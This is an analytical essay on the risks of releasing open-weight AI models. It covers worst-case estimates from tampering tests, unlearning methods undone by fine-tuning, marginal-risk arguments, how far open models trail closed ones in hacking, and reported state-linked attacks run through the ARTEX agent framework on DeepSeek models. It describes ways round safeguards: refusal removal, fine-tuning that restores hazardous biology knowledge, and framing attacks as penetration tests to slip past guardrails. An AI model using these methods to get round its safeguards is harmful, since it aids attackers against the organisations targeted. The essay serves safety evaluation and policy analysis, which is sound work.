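Some duties fit open weights poorly. The Code requires signatories to protect their weights from theft, but exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download. This duty no longer makes sense once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues add that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule can apply to a company that retrains a model and sells it, but it will do little about an anonymous account that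 uploads a version without refusals.

### The documents compared

The table compares the main release documents and rules. "Not described" means that the published accounts mention no such evidence, though a developer may have done more in private. The last three rows are rules or recommendations for future releases. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro do not fit these columns because they compare models trained on different data.

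| Document | Refusal scores | Filters off | Refusals removed | Trained for harm | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described | Outside red teamers |
| Gemma (2024) | Ratings against one rival | Yes | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with results | Yes, with results | Three reviewers, one of which published an account |
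| Inkling (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, conclusion only | Not described | Four testers, summary only |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Vetted security partners |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework (2026) | Not sufficient | Not sufficient | Recommended | Recommended | Audits with full access |
| DeepSeek policy (2026) | Not described | Required | Not described | Not described | Outside experts when needed |
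| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Not sufficient | Not sufficient | Implied for open weights | Implied for open weights | Required, with exceptions |

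## How much a worst-case estimate can support

The early case for release assumed that people would use the model the developer had tested. Tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss remove that assumption, but a release argument based on them has an unstated premise of its own:

1. The developer modified the model in several ways, and no version reached a dangerous level.
2. No attacker will find a modification that works much better.
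3. So the weights will not give anyone a dangerous level of ability.

The second premise is a prediction about everyone who will ever download the weights. The test result in the first premise supports it only if the developer's attempts come close to the best that attackers will manage.

### A developer's tests find a minimum

The worst case is the highest score over M(B), the set of all modifications that an attacker with budget B (computing power, data and expertise) could make. A developer tries only a few of these, the set T, so the figure it reports is a lower bound:

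largest score over T ≤ largest score over M(B)

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests using only prompts "can only offer a lower bound of the model's overall worst-case behavior". They recommend also changing the weights and activations, which raises the lower bound but does not establish an upper bound. Meta therefore cannot fulfill the promise in its April 2026 framework to "upper bound" a model's capabilities through fine-tuning.

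The estimate can still be too high. The inequality assumes that the attacker could do everything the developer did, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss partly on data that a novice probably could not have assembled. Scores also contain random error, so the best of several tends to be slightly inflated. For a well-funded attacker, though, the larger danger is that the developer missed something.

This could reverse a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer will keep a model private if any version scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous ability.

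| Version of the model | Invented score |
|---|---|
| As released | 20 |
| Refusals removed | 46 |
| Refusals removed, search tool added | 52 |
| The same, with training on the dangerous subject | 55 |
| The same, with better training data that an outside group finds later | 63 |

The developer sees the first four scores and publishes the weights. Its measurements are correct, but it would not have published the weights if it had tried the better data.

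To justify the release, the developer needed a reason to believe untried modifications would add less than 5 points. The shrinking gains from each step (26, 6 and 3 points) are some evidence of this, but only for the approach the developer took. A second team starting from scratch would provide better evidence. The developer could be more confident if that team also stopped at about 55 than if it reached 59 by a different route.

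It is also enough for one attacker to succeed, because that person can upload the result for everyone else. If each of 100 outside teams independently had a 2 per cent chance of finding a modification that crosses the line, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

Real teams copy one another's methods, so their chances of success are not independent, and the true chance that at least one succeeds would be lower than a calculation assuming independence suggests. Even so, a developer that thinks any single attacker is unlikely to exceed its test results cannot conclude that nobody will.

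### Predicting attacks nobody has tried

A few tests could replace many if the success of some attacks predicted the success of others. Che and colleagues looked for such patterns in 65 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They made 64 by applying eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology, and added one that TAR's designers had published. They tested these versions with five prompt-based attacks and six that change the weights or activations.

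The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. For each method, it gives the score of the version that best combined removing biology knowledge with keeping other abilities.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
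| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Testing only with prompts would have suggested that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning brought most of it back within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. TAR resisted better, but the model trained with it scored about 1.2 out of 10 on conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model. On the original Llama 3, the best prompt attack slightly outperformed the best attack on the weights or activations, so a developer that can fine-tune should still try prompts.

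The study's main predictive result is that the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, which is especially useful for a hosted model.

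The study did not directly test whether some kinds of tampering predict others, which is the harder question for open weights. Encouragingly, three underlying factors explained 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses. However, adversarial fine-tuning attacks differed from the rest and varied considerably among themselves. Developers most need to predict these attacks before publishing weights, but the failure of one fine-tuning run is weak evidence that another would fail. All the models also came from one small Llama 3 model, and larger ones may behave differently.

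Researchers also have no agreed list of attacks to try. Casper and colleagues note that most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, though merging a model with another, pruning its weights or storing them at lower precision can also weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning varies in its data, learning rate and number of steps, and testing every combination is impractical. Researchers do not yet know which combinations are redundant. They also measure an attacker's effort in different ways, including training steps, tokens, computing power and labour, so the budget B in the inequality has no standard unit. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that happen to pass the tests used.

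Few developers have reported enough testing for these problems to arise. Casper and colleagues examined the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations and found tests on modified weights only for gpt-oss. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices they propose for open weights, and most followed none. Both reviews count only what developers reported, so unpublished tests could raise the totals. Inkling came out after the second review ended. Stephen Casper co-authored both reviews and the study by Che and colleagues, so the three share some assumptions about what good testing involves.

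### How an estimate goes out of date

Attackers keep the methods they already have and gain new ones, so the set M(B) grows while the published weights stay the same. The worst case can therefore rise after release but cannot fall.

One cause is better and cheaper training. Removing refusals became much cheaper between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and new training methods can also make models more capable. Casper and colleagues point out that training on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, has raised models' performance well above what their developers advertised. They consider such hidden capacity poorly understood in open-weight models.

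New tools can have a similar effect without changing the weights. ARTEX, an open-source program for breaking into computer systems, gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google's researchers saw several groups using it from late August 2026. Its users can connect models from many providers, so a developer that tested a model before ARTEX existed may have underestimated what attackers can now do with that model.

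A stronger model can also write training examples for an open-weight model, check its work, or handle the parts of a task that it does badly. OpenAI declined a reviewer's suggestion to measure such combinations for gpt-oss. Helper models could contribute more as they improve.

In the invented example, suppose new methods add one point every three months to the developer's best score of 55. The model would reach 60 after 15 months, even though a test of the unmodified weights would still give 20. A score of 60 may be less dangerous by then than it was at release if companies have repaired the flaws that the model can find, or if suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders better. But a developer would need evidence beyond tests of the model to show that defences were improving fast enough.

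A developer could check for this by repeating its tests every year or so. OpenAI could have done so when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, but it relied on its earlier result. Some outsiders test models after release. AISI, for instance, planned to evaluate Kimi K3 once its weights were public. If outside testers do not fine-tune the model, their tests only partly replace repeated tests by the developer. The developer also already has the training data and code from the first round.

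A bad result would come too late to recall the weights, but the developer could still warn those at risk and avoid reusing the old estimate for its next model. Repeating the test several times would also show how quickly estimates go out of date. Developers need to know this to decide how far below the danger threshold a model should score before release.

### Measuring what a release adds

A fine-tuning test supplies only part of the evidence for a marginal-risk argument, which compares a new model with what people can already use. The test helps to show what the new model adds. In their 2024 framework, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also asked for evidence about existing defences and how easily new ones could meet the added risk, which the test does not provide.

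The comparison does have one advantage, which is that errors can cancel. Call the amount by which a test falls short of a model's true worst case its shortfall. Then

measured difference = true difference − (shortfall for the new model − shortfall for the baseline)

Suppose the true worst cases are 63 for the new model and 58 for the best existing open-weight model. If the tests fall 8 points short for both, they give 55 and 50, and the difference of 5 is correct. If they fall 8 points short for the new model but only 3 for the existing one, both score 55 and the new release appears to add nothing. This could easily happen, because people have had longer to learn how to get the most out of the existing model. The tests can also overstate the difference, since developers know their own models best. OpenAI probably made that error with gpt-oss, because it gave gpt-oss more training and tools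 than it gave the rival models.

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* allows for a release that reduces a risk, for example because defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. An assessment that measures only harmful ability would miss that reduction. But a developer that claims such a benefit should support it with evidence about defenders, such as how many flaws they found and fixed with the model.

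A marginal-risk finding has to be open to revision because both the models and the baseline change. For example, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration based its July 2024 decision against restrictions on the evidence at the time, so a developer cannot treat its conclusion as a finding about a new model two years later.

### Many small additions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test, serious danger begins at 60, and every developer may publish a model that scores no more than 2 points above the best one already public. After n releases, the best public score can be

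50 + 2n

Five models scoring 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 would all pass, even though the fifth would reach the danger line. Each developer would have followed the rule and correctly reported a small addition.

One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model on a particular date. The fifth model would then count as adding 10 points. Another is to add an absolute limit, as OpenAI did by first asking whether gpt-oss could reach its High level. DeepSeek's lowest risk level, by contrast, changes with the strongest open-weight model.

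The developer of the fifth model could reply that withholding it would achieve little, because a model scoring 58 is already public and a competitor will soon publish one that scores 60. This is often true of a single decision, and events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long withholding a model would delay attackers. In June, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking that AISI had tested. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a later test. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had kept to its plans, attackers would have waited at most two months for an equally capable model.

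The reply is weaker as a general policy. If five developers each justify a release by pointing to the other four, all five models become public, even though withholding all of them would have made a real difference. The reply also does not apply to a developer whose model is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, since nobody can download an equivalent yet.

By November 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had each held back either weights or hacking ability, which also made it less safe to assume that competitors would soon publish an equally dangerous model. Ding and Anderson report that China's draft export rules could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that the government considers "world-leading". As more developers hold back, attackers must wait longer for a substitute, and each further decision to withhold matters more.

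### How far open models trail in hacking

A developer may also compare its model with closed ones, in which case it matters how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

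AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did as well on these tasks as closed models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so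 good results would not necessarily carry over to a well-defended company.

AISI did not try any special methods to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for hacking might therefore be less than four months behind. AISI met few refusals, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, it complied after being asked again a few times. Removing refusals would therefore have added little for these models, and any large gain would have to come from better tools or training.

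Defenders can treat the lag as a rough warning time. If a closed model can suddenly find a new kind of flaw, they may have only a few months to repair it before a model without enforceable safeguards can find it too. But an average from past releases can't predict how long open-weight developers will need to match a particular advance. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether these developers will quickly reproduce the unusually large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

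The later test of Kimi K3 suggests that this may take longer. AISI and its American counterpart had models write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 was the best open-weight model but was far behind the leading American ones. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability if the closed models have just made a big advance. AISI's estimate also covers only hacking, so a developer cannot use it to argue that its model is equally far behind in biology.

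### Attacks that used DeepSeek

Reports of real attacks show how people choose to use a model, which tests of its capabilities don't measure. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China. The group used ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms.

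The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that attackers had broken into the networks of nine organisations and been active there. The company also told CyberScoop that about 140 organisations had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*, but that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

The attacks differed from earlier ones mainly in speed and scale. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers typing by hand entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike thinks the system probably lets one operator pursue more targets at once with a wider range of techniques. The techniques were familiar. For example, in an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent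 an old file of authentication keys, which the agent used to read officials' email.

This is good evidence that a state-linked group found a model from an open-weight developer useful in serious attacks, but much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing weights. The published accounts do not establish whether the hackers ran DeepSeek on their own machines or through a hosted service, or whether they had modified it. If they used a hosted service, DeepSeek could in principle have closed their accounts, and the attacks would be stronger evidence about its monitoring than about its decision to release weights. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and a human operator stepped in at important points.

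Measuring marginal risk requires knowing what the same hackers could have done with ARTEX and another model, or with no model. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports a claim by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The increase could partly reflect other changes over the same period, such as more staff or new orders. TeamT5 also found one group using Anthropic's closed Claude Code inside a company's systems, so some of these attackers had alternatives to open-weight models.

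The attacks reveal two weaknesses in the usual worst-case estimate. The first is that developers mostly test what a model can do alone. In OpenAI's network tests, for example, gpt-oss had to complete a whole attack without help and scored zero. Vapor Panda's operator, however, chose the targets, supplied stolen information and redirected the agents. A model that cannot finish an attack alone may still let a skilled person carry out many more of them. Measuring this would require an uplift study with experienced hackers.

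The other weakness is that a score for maximum ability leaves out cost. An FBI alert of November 2026 found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the ARTEX systems it analysed. The alert, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attributed this to the models' adequate ability, low price and lack of "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". If so, these attackers could describe an attack as a security test instead of having to remove the models' refusals.

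AISI's figures show how large the price differences are. At the companies' advertised prices, a network test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CrowdStrike reported that ARTEX's planning agents used about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, or 14 times as many. At the same rates, that would cost

14 × $85 ≈ $1,190 with Opus, and 14 × $1.19 ≈ $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro

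This comparison is rough, because the hackers may have used a different DeepSeek model and a different mix of input and output. But someone who wants to attack 200 organisations may prefer a moderately capable model at $17 to a better one at $1,190. TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, which is more capable than the DeepSeek models hackers were using, and thought they found it too expensive to run.
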